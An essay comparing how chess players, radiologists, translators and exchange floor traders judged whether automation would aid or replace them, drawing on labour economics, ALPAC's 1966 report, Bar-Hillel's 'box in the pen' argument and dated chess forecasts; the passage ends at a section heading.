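# Tool or Competitor: How Chess Players, Radiologists, Translators and Traders Judged Automation

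## The question and the four cases

When a machine begins to do part of a skilled trade, the people in that trade have to judge whether it will help them or replace them, usually while it still does the work badly. Chess players, radiologists, translators and the traders who shouted orders on exchange floors all made that judgement in public. The best chess players now have almost no chance against a program on a phone, yet people still buy tickets to watch them. Most of the trading floors have closed. Radiologists are busier than they were before software could read scans. Many translators now correct machine drafts instead of writing their own.

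### Tool, competitor, displacement

A *tool* is a machine that makes an expert's own work better or faster, so that customers still want the expert. A *competitor* is a machine whose output customers accept in place of the expert's. Economists make nearly the same distinction when they say automation both complements labour and substitutes for it. Autor (2015) used that distinction in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* to explain why machines had not wiped out most jobs.

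"Tool" and "competitor" describe how people use a machine, and the same program can be both. The Belgian translators' federation BKVT surveyed 114 of its members about their business in 2024. *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (The Brussels Times, 2025) reported that 85 per cent of them used AI in their own work, and that just over a third had lost turnover, partly because clients had switched to AI services. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a translator can save time with AI and also lose clients to it.

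A *task* is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A *job* is the set of tasks one person is paid to do. Economists often use radiologists as an example because so much of their job is work other than reading scans. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) lists consulting with patients, coordinating with other physicians, managing staff, documenting findings and keeping up with research. A machine that reads scans takes over one task and leaves the radiologist the others.

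Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2026) that automation can raise or lower the skill that the rest of a job demands, and so the value of that work, depending on which tasks it takes over. They compare two kinds of clerk whose jobs seemed equally likely to disappear forty years ago. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic but left the hard reconciliations, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 per cent while their employment fell 32 per cent. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had been the difficult part of the job, and left counting and stocking. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 per cent and their employment grew 175 per cent.

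*Displacement* is the loss of work, income or posts that follows when a machine does what people earned their living by doing. Economists often use the word more narrowly. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, uses "displacement effect" only for the shift of tasks from labour to capital, whatever then happens to employment. The wider sense suits the four professions better, because many of their members never held a post that they could lose. A self-employed translator who loses clients earns less but still counts as a translator in the statistics. Employment figures would also mislead about the inventory clerks, by placing them among the winners.

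### Four forecasts inside one question

"Will it replace us?" sounds like one question, but an answer needs four separate forecasts:

1. When will the machine match the expert at the task?
2. After that, does a person still add anything to what the machine does?
3. Will demand for the work grow?
4. Who decides whether the machine comes into use?

Someone can be right about three of these and still be badly wrong about the outcome.

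Whether a machine matches an expert settles less than people tend to assume, because most tools beat people at the task they are built for; Autor and Thompson mention chainsaws, pocket calculators and airplanes. Chess has the clearest measure of whether a machine has caught up, because players have an Elo rating, which rises and falls with their results against other rated players. When Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana played for the world title in 2018, both had ratings above 2,800, and the free program Stockfish was rated around 3,400, as Edmonds (2018) reported in *Escaping checkmate*. Translation and radiology have no such common scale, so people in those fields can disagree about whether the machine has caught up even when they look at the same evidence.

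How much a person can still add to a program depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which a program finds 95 per cent of the lung nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90 per cent. Out of 100 nodules, the program misses five. If the radiologist's misses are independent of the program's, the radiologist will catch four or five of those, and the pair will find about 99.5 per cent. If the radiologist misses the same five, the pair finds 95 and the radiologist adds nothing. Even the good case assumes that the radiologist accepts the program's correct findings and rejects its false alarms, which is harder than it sounds. Chess players call a person and a machine working as one team a *centaur*, and whether centaurs beat machines alone can be tested.

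The amount of work available depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a machine multiplies what a worker produces in an hour by A, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity is a constant e. Hours of human work are then multiplied by A^(e − 1). If the machine doubles output per hour, an elasticity of 1.5 gives 41 per cent more hours, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 29 per cent fewer, and an elasticity of 1 leaves hours unchanged. So even a pure tool, one that never works without its expert, can put experts out of work. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, make the same point about pay, showing that a technology that helps workers at their current tasks can lower their real wages, especially where demand is inelastic.

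Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as an ageing population, and it can be hard to establish even in hindsight. In 2026 the Harvard economist David Cutler and co-authors argued that declining use of medical imaging had let the United States manage without more radiologists. Radiologists and other researchers objected in a commentary that the claim relied on a study ending in 2016 and that CT and MRI use had risen substantially since, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026). Radiologists have an interest in showing that demand has grown, but the objection about the dates is fair.

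Someone other than the expert often decides whether to adopt automation. Chess officials forbid players any electronic help during a game, which keeps out a far stronger competitor. They banned the Georgian champion Gaioz Nigalidze for three years after a phone was found in a toilet cubicle he had been visiting during play. In American radiology, the Food and Drug Administration has to clear a device before a hospital can buy it. A translator's client can switch to machine translation without anyone's permission. On an exchange, the management decides, under lobbying from members. The London Metal Exchange wanted to move entirely to screens in 2021, but its remaining floor traders pressed it to keep the trading floor. It agreed to keep one of its two daily floor sessions for as long as more than six member firms would take part, according to Fortune's *Landlines and leather benches* (2025).

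### Chess players, radiologists, translators and floor traders

Professional chess players compete for prize money, and many also coach, commentate or help stronger players prepare. Their machine is the *engine*, a computer program that plays chess. Dietrich Prinz, a colleague of Alan Turing, wrote the first in 1951; it needed twenty minutes to analyse the board and could not castle. By 1988 the machine Deep Thought could beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a regular tournament game. The question was open from those first programs until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Players now train with engines that none of them can hope to beat. In late November 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Javokhir Sindorov of Uzbekistan were playing for the world title (Euronews, *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown*, 2026). The prize fund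 was 2.5 million dollars, according to UZA's *Sindorov va Gukesh o‘rtasidagi jahon chempionligi bahsining mukofot jamg‘armasi ma’lum* (2026).

Radiologists are physicians who read X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasounds and other images to help diagnose disease. Ten years ago they wrote their reports from the images alone. AI systems can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some draft a preliminary interpretation, as Wu (2026) describes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. The question of whether computers will replace radiologists became pressing in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would within five years, and it remains open. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, and the number of radiologists was still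 rising.

Translators work with written text, unlike interpreters, who work with speech. They had used software for years before the question became urgent, mainly databases of previously translated sentences. Neural machine translation, which produces a whole draft, came into general use from 2016, and generative AI followed in 2022. Much of the trade has since moved to *post-editing*, correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. In China, according to figures in 樊 (2026), *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, machines alone now deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks, and post-editing accounts for about another 40 per cent. The industry's output fell in 2025, though the official count leaves out technology firms that sell AI translation. The number of people in the trade, about 6.87 million, was still growing by 0.9 per cent a year.

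Official estimates of the number of American translators and interpreters have fallen slightly. Slator, a language-industry news service, gave the estimate for 2023 as 78,300 jobs. O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives a national figure of 75,300 for 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025. These figures come from separate editions of the estimates, so the fall of nearly 6 per cent is weak evidence of a decline at best. They also include interpreters, whose work in hospitals and courts is different from translation. The Bureau's median wage of 60,170 dollars excludes the self-employed, who are 28 per cent of the occupation and whose income would probably be affected first if clients changed their habits.

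Floor traders worked by *open outcry*: they stood in a pit and made deals by voice and hand signal, mostly in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Farmers, banks and oil companies used these markets to find out what things were worth and to hedge their risks, according to *The end of an era* (2021), by the futures industry's trade body, FIA. Some traders, called *brokers*, filled customers' orders for a commission, while others, called *locals*, traded for their own account and made their living from small price differences. Much of the skill was specific to the trading floor. Farley Owens, a former clerk and trader at the Chicago Board of Trade, told Smith for *Farewell open outcry* (2021) that being tall helped, because a local had to catch the brokers' eyes. An electronic exchange matches buy and sell orders by computer, so height gives a trader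 no advantage there.

Traders faced the question through the 1990s and early 2000s. London's futures exchange, LIFFE, closed its trading floor soon after losing its contract on German government bonds, the Bund, to an electronic rival. The change took longer in Chicago, where, by Smith's account, open outcry still had 30 per cent of volume in 2005 and only about 1 per cent when the futures pits shut in 2015. The South China Morning Post reported in *Chicago futures pits closing bell rings for last time* that the last person out of the corn pit that day had been a broker for more than 35 years. Cboe, an exchange for options (contracts that give a right, without a duty, to buy or sell), has kept its Chicago floor, which its *The Legacy of Open Outcry Trading* describes as the largest options pit in the world.

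| Profession | Arrival of the machine | State of the profession in 2025–26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | First program 1951; win over the world champion 1997 | Human title matches continue, with a 2.5 million dollar fund in 2026; players train with engines but may not consult them during a game | Edmonds; UZA |
| Radiologists | Image-reading AI, a live issue since 2016 | Numbers growing; American workload at or near historic highs | Knowable Magazine; Neiman Health Policy Institute |
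| Translators | Neural translation 2016; generative AI 2022 | 73,900 American jobs, interpreters included; post-editing widespread | Bureau of Labor Statistics; 樊 |
| Floor traders | Electronic trading, mainly from the 1990s | Most pits closed; Cboe's options floor survives, and eight firms still trade on the London Metal Exchange's | Cboe; Fortune |

### Four famous cases

These four professions are not a random sample, because people remember them for striking events, such as a champion's defeat on front pages around the world or a confident prediction that people used to mock radiologists and later its author. Trades in which a machine arrived, did roughly what everyone expected and changed the work a little are missing because they do not make good stories. Wrong forecasts are probably also overrepresented, since people seldom quote a forecast twenty years later if it came true. Counting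 outcomes across the four therefore cannot show that one skilled profession in four disappears, or that experts usually misjudge automation.

Measuring frequencies requires a dataset like Autor and Thompson's, which covers 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. In that data, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation requires was associated with 18 per cent higher wages, and employment tended to move in the opposite direction. Four well-documented cases instead provide detail about who said what, on what grounds, and which of the four forecasts failed.

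Not all four professions misjudged the machine. The exchange members who expected their floors to last did, and so did the chess players who thought a program would never beat the best of them. Translators are harder to classify, because their income, their numbers and their daily work have not all changed in the same direction. Radiologists have so far been right. Nearly a decade ago, Langlotz replied to Hinton that radiologists who use AI would replace radiologists who don't, and the profession has kept growing. Hinton, an outsider, was wrong about the timing. The judgment on radiologists could still change, because it rests on ten years of experience, and in chess forty-six years passed between Prinz's program and Kasparov's defeat.

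## The view that the machine would remain an aid

For most of those forty-six years, the evidence supported the people who said that no machine would beat the best players. Programmers could not get a computer to follow all the rules of chess until 1958, and no program played as well as an average tournament player until MacHack-6 in 1966. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, who had built Deep Thought as graduate students, give these dates in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990). The people who expected machines to remain aids in translation and radiology also had good reasons, some of which still hold.

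### Chess: imagination and calculation

In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. *Chess and Computers*, by the chess historian Edward Winter, reprints a British magazine's account of the programme. Yuri Averbakh expected that in about 35 years scientists would be able to build a machine to compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, disagreed, arguing that a machine could not play better chess than a man, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human fantasy. David Bronstein guessed that men and machines would have separate championships.

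Averbakh was, if anything, too cautious, since a grandmaster lost a tournament game to a machine 25 years later. Bronstein described roughly the arrangement that chess has now. Smyslov's comparison with music fails because somebody has to judge a composition, while checkmate ends a game whether or not anyone finds the moves imaginative.

Others hedged their predictions. I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote in the same year that humans would probably keep the world title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain", as later happened. Bobby Fischer, who would become world champion in 1972, told young readers of *Boys' Life* in August 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, because that could hardly be as difficult as putting a man on the moon. He hoped it would not happen in his lifetime, but it did.

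Garry Kasparov was much surer of himself. Asked at a press conference in Paris in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he said "No way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who had difficulties against computers. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat Larsen at a tournament in Long Beach, California, where it tied for first place with Anthony Miles. In 1989 a French magazine asked Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. He called the idea ridiculous and said a machine would always be "a tool to help the player work and prepare". He counted intuition and imagination as part of intelligence, and asked whether the interviewer could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview.

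This accurately described the situation in 1989. Bronstein had used a Soviet computer's endgame database in 1975 to analyse an adjourned game, which he went on to win. Kevin Spraggett, a Canadian grandmaster, had used Deep Thought to help him prepare for a qualifying match for the world title, with no discernible effect. In October 1989 Kasparov easily beat an experimental version of Deep Thought in a two-game match.

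Programs also made mistakes that no human player would make. A program that searches eight half-moves ahead cannot detect the loss of a knight on the ninth, and early programs sometimes threw away pawns and pieces for no apparent reason. Programmers called this the horizon effect. They reduced it by continuing the search until no captures were pending, but anyone who had seen it could reasonably conclude that the machine did not understand the game.

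Bob Meadley, an Australian reader of Winter's column, responded to Kasparov by asking why a program could not have sound technique and strategy without originality, and pointed out that chess had had some dull champions. Winter thought the answer might depend on whether machines would become so good at analysing variations that their inability to plan would hardly matter.

Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, estimated how much extra speed would improve its play. Each extra half-move of depth multiplied the number of positions to examine by about six, and had added roughly 200 rating points. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, and its planned successor would examine about a billion, some 1,300 times as many. Since 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 is 1,296, the extra speed would allow four more half-moves, worth 800 points. That would put the new machine at about 3,400, or 500 points above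 Kasparov's record. Its builders thought it might beat him as soon as 1992.

Kasparov accepted that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the very best players could prepare to exploit its weaknesses. He lost in 1997, five years later than the builders had predicted, and then began to argue that a person and a machine together would beat either alone.

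Smyslov changed his mind too. In April 2004 he was preparing a book of his best games and using a computer as a tool to check them. He found one mistake after another in a game he had thought one of his finest, and said, "Yes, the computer can outdo anyone now."

Chess players still kept an audience, for a reason the American chess writer Fred Reinfeld had given in 1960. He wrote that most of the game's colour and suspense comes from the players' mistakes, and that nothing grows tiresome like too much perfection. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, predicted in 1968 that a successful chess machine would make the game more popular than ever. Neither argument depended on machines staying weak.

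### The box in the pen

In 1951, three years before the first small demonstration of machine translation, J. E. Holmström told Unesco that a machine's style would be "atrocious". He said translation was an art, full of personal choices that nobody could reduce to a code. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine Translation and Human Translation*, points out that Holmström's view was pure speculation.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had a better argument, and his livelihood did not depend on translating. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on the subject. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 researchers were working on it full-time. He thought the many who were aiming at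 fully automatic, high-quality translation were wasting their time.

Bar-Hillel set out his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen without noticing the choice. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

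Grammar does not help, because both meanings of "pen" fit the sentence. Warren Weaver, the American mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge. Here they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The story never mentions this, and no dictionary for translation programs included it.

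Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why someone could not simply give the machine that knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He added that even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people infer facts they have never stored. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody had a serious scheme for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

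He conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turned up occasionally, he argued, any service that promised the quality of a qualified translator would need a post-editor. He also warned researchers against judging the remaining work by their early progress. They had solved the easy 80 per cent, he said, but the other 20 would take many times the effort, and a few per cent could never be solved.

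Bar-Hillel made this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the appendix he concluded that full automation at high quality was out of the question for the foreseeable future, which was right for more than fifty years. In the main article he called it unattainable altogether, and Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that even for scientific texts the machine's quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators". The stronger claim assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. Neural systems learn much of that knowledge from the enormous quantities of text they are trained on, and current ones correctly translate sentences about toy boxes and playpens. Weaver's idea of looking at the surrounding words was closer to the method that eventually worked.

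One of Bar-Hillel's warnings applies better to fluent neural translation than to anything a computer produced in 1960. Some researchers wanted smooth output that was right about 95 per cent of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous, because a reader could not tell which sentences were wrong. He preferred clumsy output that gave the post-editor several renderings to choose from.

### What ALPAC measured

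In 1964 the American agencies that funded machine translation research, including the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, got a committee to advise them on it. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), based its conclusions on costs, delays and reading tests, and contained very little philosophy.

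The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division used a Russian-to-English system and had people correct its output, which cost 36 dollars per thousand Russian words. The division's own translators cost 40 dollars and outside contractors 33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that contracted work out to freelancers, charged 16 dollars per thousand English words. A Russian text usually gets longer in English, but not by nearly enough to close that gap. The 36-dollar figure also excluded overheads and equipment.

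The machine route was also slow, averaging 109 days per document, mostly because of editing, production and queues. The freelance service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. In a test with physics texts, readers of raw machine output scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than readers of human translations. Post-editing reduced the gap to 13 per cent.

ALPAC also asked 23 translators to translate one passage of a Russian book on cybernetics and to post-edit a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks, but the four fastest slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. The experiment was small and the machine was poor, but the results suggest why skilled translators and their employers might disagree about whether a machine is helpful.

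The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended machine aids instead. It was encouraged by the example of the West German armed forces, whose computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a trial, four translators took 66 per cent longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. The physicist R. T. Beyer, who had tried post-editing and found it no quicker than translating, wrote that he did not "yet" feel obliged to sabotage the machinery to save his job.

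Victor Yngve of MIT agreed with the committee about the machines of the day but disagreed about the future. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, and he expected it to be economical by then because computers were improving so quickly. He declined to guess when this would happen, but his prediction turned out to be right.

ALPAC's other important premise was that there was no shortage of translators. The United States Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one, and the freelance service used only some 300 of its 4,000 contractors in a typical month. The committee was puzzled that anyone wanted to spend large sums on mechanising a depressed trade of fewer than 5,000 people.

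ALPAC's assessment of demand, based on the orders customers placed at 1966 prices, was sound for American government translation in 1965 but a poor guide to demand elsewhere, or at a price near zero. Hutchins describes how Canada and the European institutions soon needed far more translation than the profession could supply, and how by 2001 people were using free programs to translate e-mails and web pages, mostly text that nobody would have paid a translator for.

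The report probably also helped make its forecast come true. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

### Kay's amanuensis

Martin Kay, a computational linguist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described in detail what a good aid would look like in *The proper place of men and machines in language translation* (Kay, 1980). He called it a "translator's amanuensis", meaning a kind of secretary. It would begin as a word processor with a dictionary and a record of how the translator had already rendered words and phrases. The machine would draft translations only later, under the translator's tight control and with prompts to the translator in uncertain cases.

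His case against going straight to full automation included a calculation reproduced in the University of Arizona lecture notes *Advanced Topics in Natural Language Processing*. If a program gets each decision right 90 per cent of the time, and a stretch of text calls for seven decisions, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent. If the program cannot identify which decisions are doubtful, the person correcting it has to check everything, so a program that is right 99 per cent of the time saves hardly more checking than one that is right half the time. A program that flagged its doubtful decisions would be much more useful, even if it made as many mistakes.

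Kay thought that an aid could become more than an aid. In the abstract to the 1997 reprint of *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, he says that gradual improvements to the amanuensis "could eventually lead to the original goal of machine translation". People who later cited his workstation as a model of partnership tended to omit this.

Kay misjudged where the improvement would come from. In *Machines and People in Translation* (1989), he argued that automatic translation could only be as good as the linguistic theory behind it, and that linguistics had not advanced enough since ALPAC to make a difference. Systems that learn from examples do not need that theory. In *Machine Translation* (1997), he described an early IBM system that took virtually all its knowledge from the statistics of existing translations, but he still did not think full automation was realistic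 for the foreseeable future.

In the 1990s translators got commercial workstations of a kind they had been requesting since at least 1978 (Hutchins 1999). These combined dictionaries and word processing with a *translation memory*, a store of earlier translations that the translator could search and reuse. Translators became noticeably less hostile to the technology. In 2001, fifteen years before neural translation came into general use, Hutchins wrote that there was "now no doubt" that computer systems were aids to human translators and not rivals.

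### Radiologists who use AI

Radiologists have summed up this view with Langlotz's reply to Hinton: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." Langlotz used the sentence at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in Chicago on 27 November 2017, according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017* (2017), and later published it as the conclusion of an editorial, *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (Langlotz, 2019). A speaker for the Chinese Society of Radiology quoted it at a conference in 2021 and said that it was becoming reality in China, according to the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*.

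Langlotz compared AI to an autopilot, which handles the tedious parts of a flight while the pilot sits ready for a malfunction or a storm. In the same editorial, he called the idea of an artificial general intelligence that would replace radiologists "fanciful", as Walter reported in *4 key reasons AI won't replace radiologists*. A white paper from the European Society of Radiology, *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence* (2019), asked whether AI would replace radiologists and answered "NO". It accepted that algorithms would do many routine tasks faster and better, but based its answer on the complexity of the clinical problems that radiologists solve.

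In *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2018), some radiologists recalled that ultrasound and MRI had once looked like threats but had strengthened the profession, and asked, "Why should it be different now?" One answer is that ultrasound and MRI produced more images for radiologists to interpret, whereas AI does some of the interpreting. Robert Schier, a practising radiologist, was less confident. Radiology Business' *If you think AI will never replace radiologists* quotes his view that computers able to read scans accurately would "upend the practice of radiology", with only the extent and the date in doubt.

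Langlotz's sentence is easy to agree with, partly because it leaves out how many radiologists there will be. It would come true even if half the profession used AI to do the work of the whole. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025) tries to estimate that number, which depends on demand for scans, by modelling radiologists' work task by task. It concludes that job losses are unlikely within five years, because it expects growth in imaging to offset the gains in productivity.

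The sentence also assumes that hospitals will still want a radiologist to read scans. A program that hospitals trusted to read scans alone would replace radiologists whether or not they used AI. Stanford DBDS's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post* quotes Langlotz's answer: "A human plus a machine is better than either one alone." He said that this had been true since he began studying AI in the 1980s. It may not stay true as the machine improves.

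### Understanding, context, tacit skill and trust

Smyslov, Kasparov, Holmström and Bar-Hillel all made much the same argument, that experts rely on a human ability, such as imagination or knowledge of the world, and that a machine without it cannot do the work as well. They were generally right about how experts worked and what the machines of their day lacked. But their conclusion also assumes, though they seldom said so, that the work cannot be done without that ability and that a machine cannot acquire it in some other way.

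A machine could play chess well without playing as people do. Hsu and colleagues wrote that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little", and looking far ahead was enough. Translation did require some of the knowledge that people use. Bar-Hillel was right that a good translation of his sentence depends on knowing something about boxes and pens, but machines acquired that knowledge in a way he had not considered.

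A machine can learn from what experts do even if they cannot explain it. This weakens the defence based on tacit skill, the kind that experts cannot put into words and that Holmström's "uncodifiable" choices describe well, although that defence had looked safer. Deep Thought already learned this way to a small extent. Its builders took 900 games by masters and, without needing the masters to explain anything, had a program adjust some 120 settings until the machine's preferred moves matched the masters' as closely as possible.

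Trust is a different kind of reason because it concerns the customers more than the machine. Patients may want a physician to answer for a diagnosis even if a program is more accurate. Exchange members similarly believed that customers would always want the trading floor. But customers vary, and Bar-Hillel himself thought that in very many situations people would be satisfied with less than high quality. Someone who wants the gist of a web page does not need a translator to vouch for it. The European white paper also warned that doctors might trust computers too much and follow their recommendations out of awe.

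For someone choosing a career, when a forecast fails can matter more than whether it fails. A 25-year-old who became a translator in 1966, relying on the ALPAC report, would have been 75 when neural systems came into general use. A 25-year-old who became a translator in 2001, reassured by Hutchins, would have been 40.

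## The view that the machine would replace the profession

People who expected machines to take over expert work could argue from results, without claiming that a machine would understand chess or Russian. A chess program has a rating and a scan-reading program has an error rate, and both tend to improve as computers get faster and programmers copy each other's best ideas. There is no obvious reason for the improvement to stop at the level of the best human. Once a program is good enough, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas each new American radiologist needs ten or eleven years of training after college, according to a trainee's account in The New Republic (2024).

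Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, began organising computer chess tournaments in 1970. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2006), he recalls that at every stage somebody said the programs would never get any better, which he puts down partly to grandmasters "defending their turf". He explains that early programs used rules of thumb to discard moves that looked bad, such as putting a knight on the edge of the board. Newborn reckons that rule is right 98 per cent of the time, but the exciting moves are in the other 2 per cent. A program that examines every move will find them if it is fast enough, so a faster computer eventually catches up with a slower one that has cleverer rules. Computers were getting faster regardless of any interest in chess, so the programs kept improving.

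This argument gives a direction but no date. Its supporters supplied the dates themselves, and most of them were too early.

### Dates for a computer champion

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics admired.

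Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints their reasons. They had a program that proved theorems, and they knew of another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that could play rudimentary chess. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Chess programs were too few and too new for anyone to estimate a date from their rate of progress. A computer beat the world champion forty years after the speech.

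When William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, asked Simon by e-mail for the reference to his forecast, Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He was right that computers would surpass the human champions, but a young professional who gave up chess in 1957 because of his forecast would have missed an entire career. The clause about the rules has proved more accurate than the date, because chess officials do keep computers out of human competition and no machine has ever held the title.

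In August 1968, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh, John McCarthy, an AI professor at Stanford, lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him 500 pounds that he was wrong. McCarthy accepted, and Donald Michie, their host, took half of his side of the bet. Levy and Newborn (1982) tell the story in *The Levy Bet*. McCarthy knew how weak the programs were, since a Soviet one had recently beaten his own.

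For most of the decade Levy saw no point in playing a formal match, because no program was good enough. By 1977 he was less relaxed, and told Sports Illustrated (1977) that he would "need odds the next time". Newborn told the magazine that the best players had come to laugh seven years earlier, had now come to watch, and in another seven years would come to learn. Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating the mainframe program CHESS 4.7, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He then offered to renew it, but only for five years, and found no takers. His business partner told the Star Tribune that Levy had avoided a ten-year term because his own company's programs would soon be able to beat him. Deep Thought beat him in 1989, twenty-one years after McCarthy had bet that a program would do so within ten. *ComputerChess History* describes the defeat as more decisive than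 most people had imagined.

The fairest test of the experts' predictions comes from the 1982 North American Computer Chess Championship. On the last evening, some of the participants guessed when a program might become world champion. Newborn, whose own program was called Ostrich, thought it could happen within five years. Mike Valvo, a strong chess player, said about ten. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote chess programs for home computers, said fifteen. Ken Thompson, who had built Belle, the reigning computer champion, thought it would take more than twenty, and a few people said never. The most common guess was 2000 or shortly afterwards.

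| Forecast | Made in | Computer to be champion by | Compared with Deep Blue's win in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Newborn | 1982 | 1987 | 10 years too early |
| Valvo | 1982 | 1992 | 5 years too early |
| The Spracklens | 1982 | 1997 | Correct |
| Thompson | 1982 | After 2002 | At least 5 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | 1992 at the earliest | Up to 5 years too early |
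| Jim Adams, Association for Computing Machinery | 1990 | 1994 | 3 years too early |

Compute! (1990), a computer magazine, printed Adams's forecast just after Kasparov had beaten Deep Thought. Apart from those who said never, the forecasters of 1982 and 1990 missed the date by ten years at most. By then the programs had been playing in tournaments for over a decade, so forecasters could see how fast they were improving. But knowing the machines well was not enough to get the date right, since Thompson had the best program in the world and was among the most pessimistic.

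In *Chess*, the columnist William Hartston (1994) wrote that programmers had predicted twenty years earlier that the champion would lose within ten years, and that grandmasters had said ten years earlier that no computer would ever play at their level. "Both were wrong," he wrote, three years before Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue. Hartston had just seen Fritz 2, running on an ordinary Pentium processor, beat Kasparov, Nigel Short, Viswanathan Anand, Vladimir Kramnik and Boris Gelfand in one day of five-minute games, though Kasparov won the play-off for first place 4–1. Machines reached the top in fast chess first because a person with five minutes for a whole game cannot check for the small tactical errors that a computer catches.

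Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in New York in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 in 1996. A one-game difference over six games is weak evidence about which player is stronger. A few years later, Kramnik and Kasparov drew matches against programs running on much slower machines, which suggests that the best people and the best programs were about level for a while.

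Chess engines then pulled ahead of the best human players. By 2005 Newborn thought an ordinary PC was probably as good as Deep Blue, and by 2018 Stockfish was rated nearly 600 points above the two best humans. In the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game on average. For a gap of 600, that is about 0.03, or three points from a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

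Newborn said the long experiment had shown that playing chess better than people is "a problem of computation". Deep Blue's win settled that question, but not whether anyone would still pay to watch people play. Short was the third strongest player in the world when The Spectator (1989) told him about Deep Thought's success. "Maybe I should start to look for a second career," he said, but four years later he played Kasparov for the world title.

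### Six rules and 250 words

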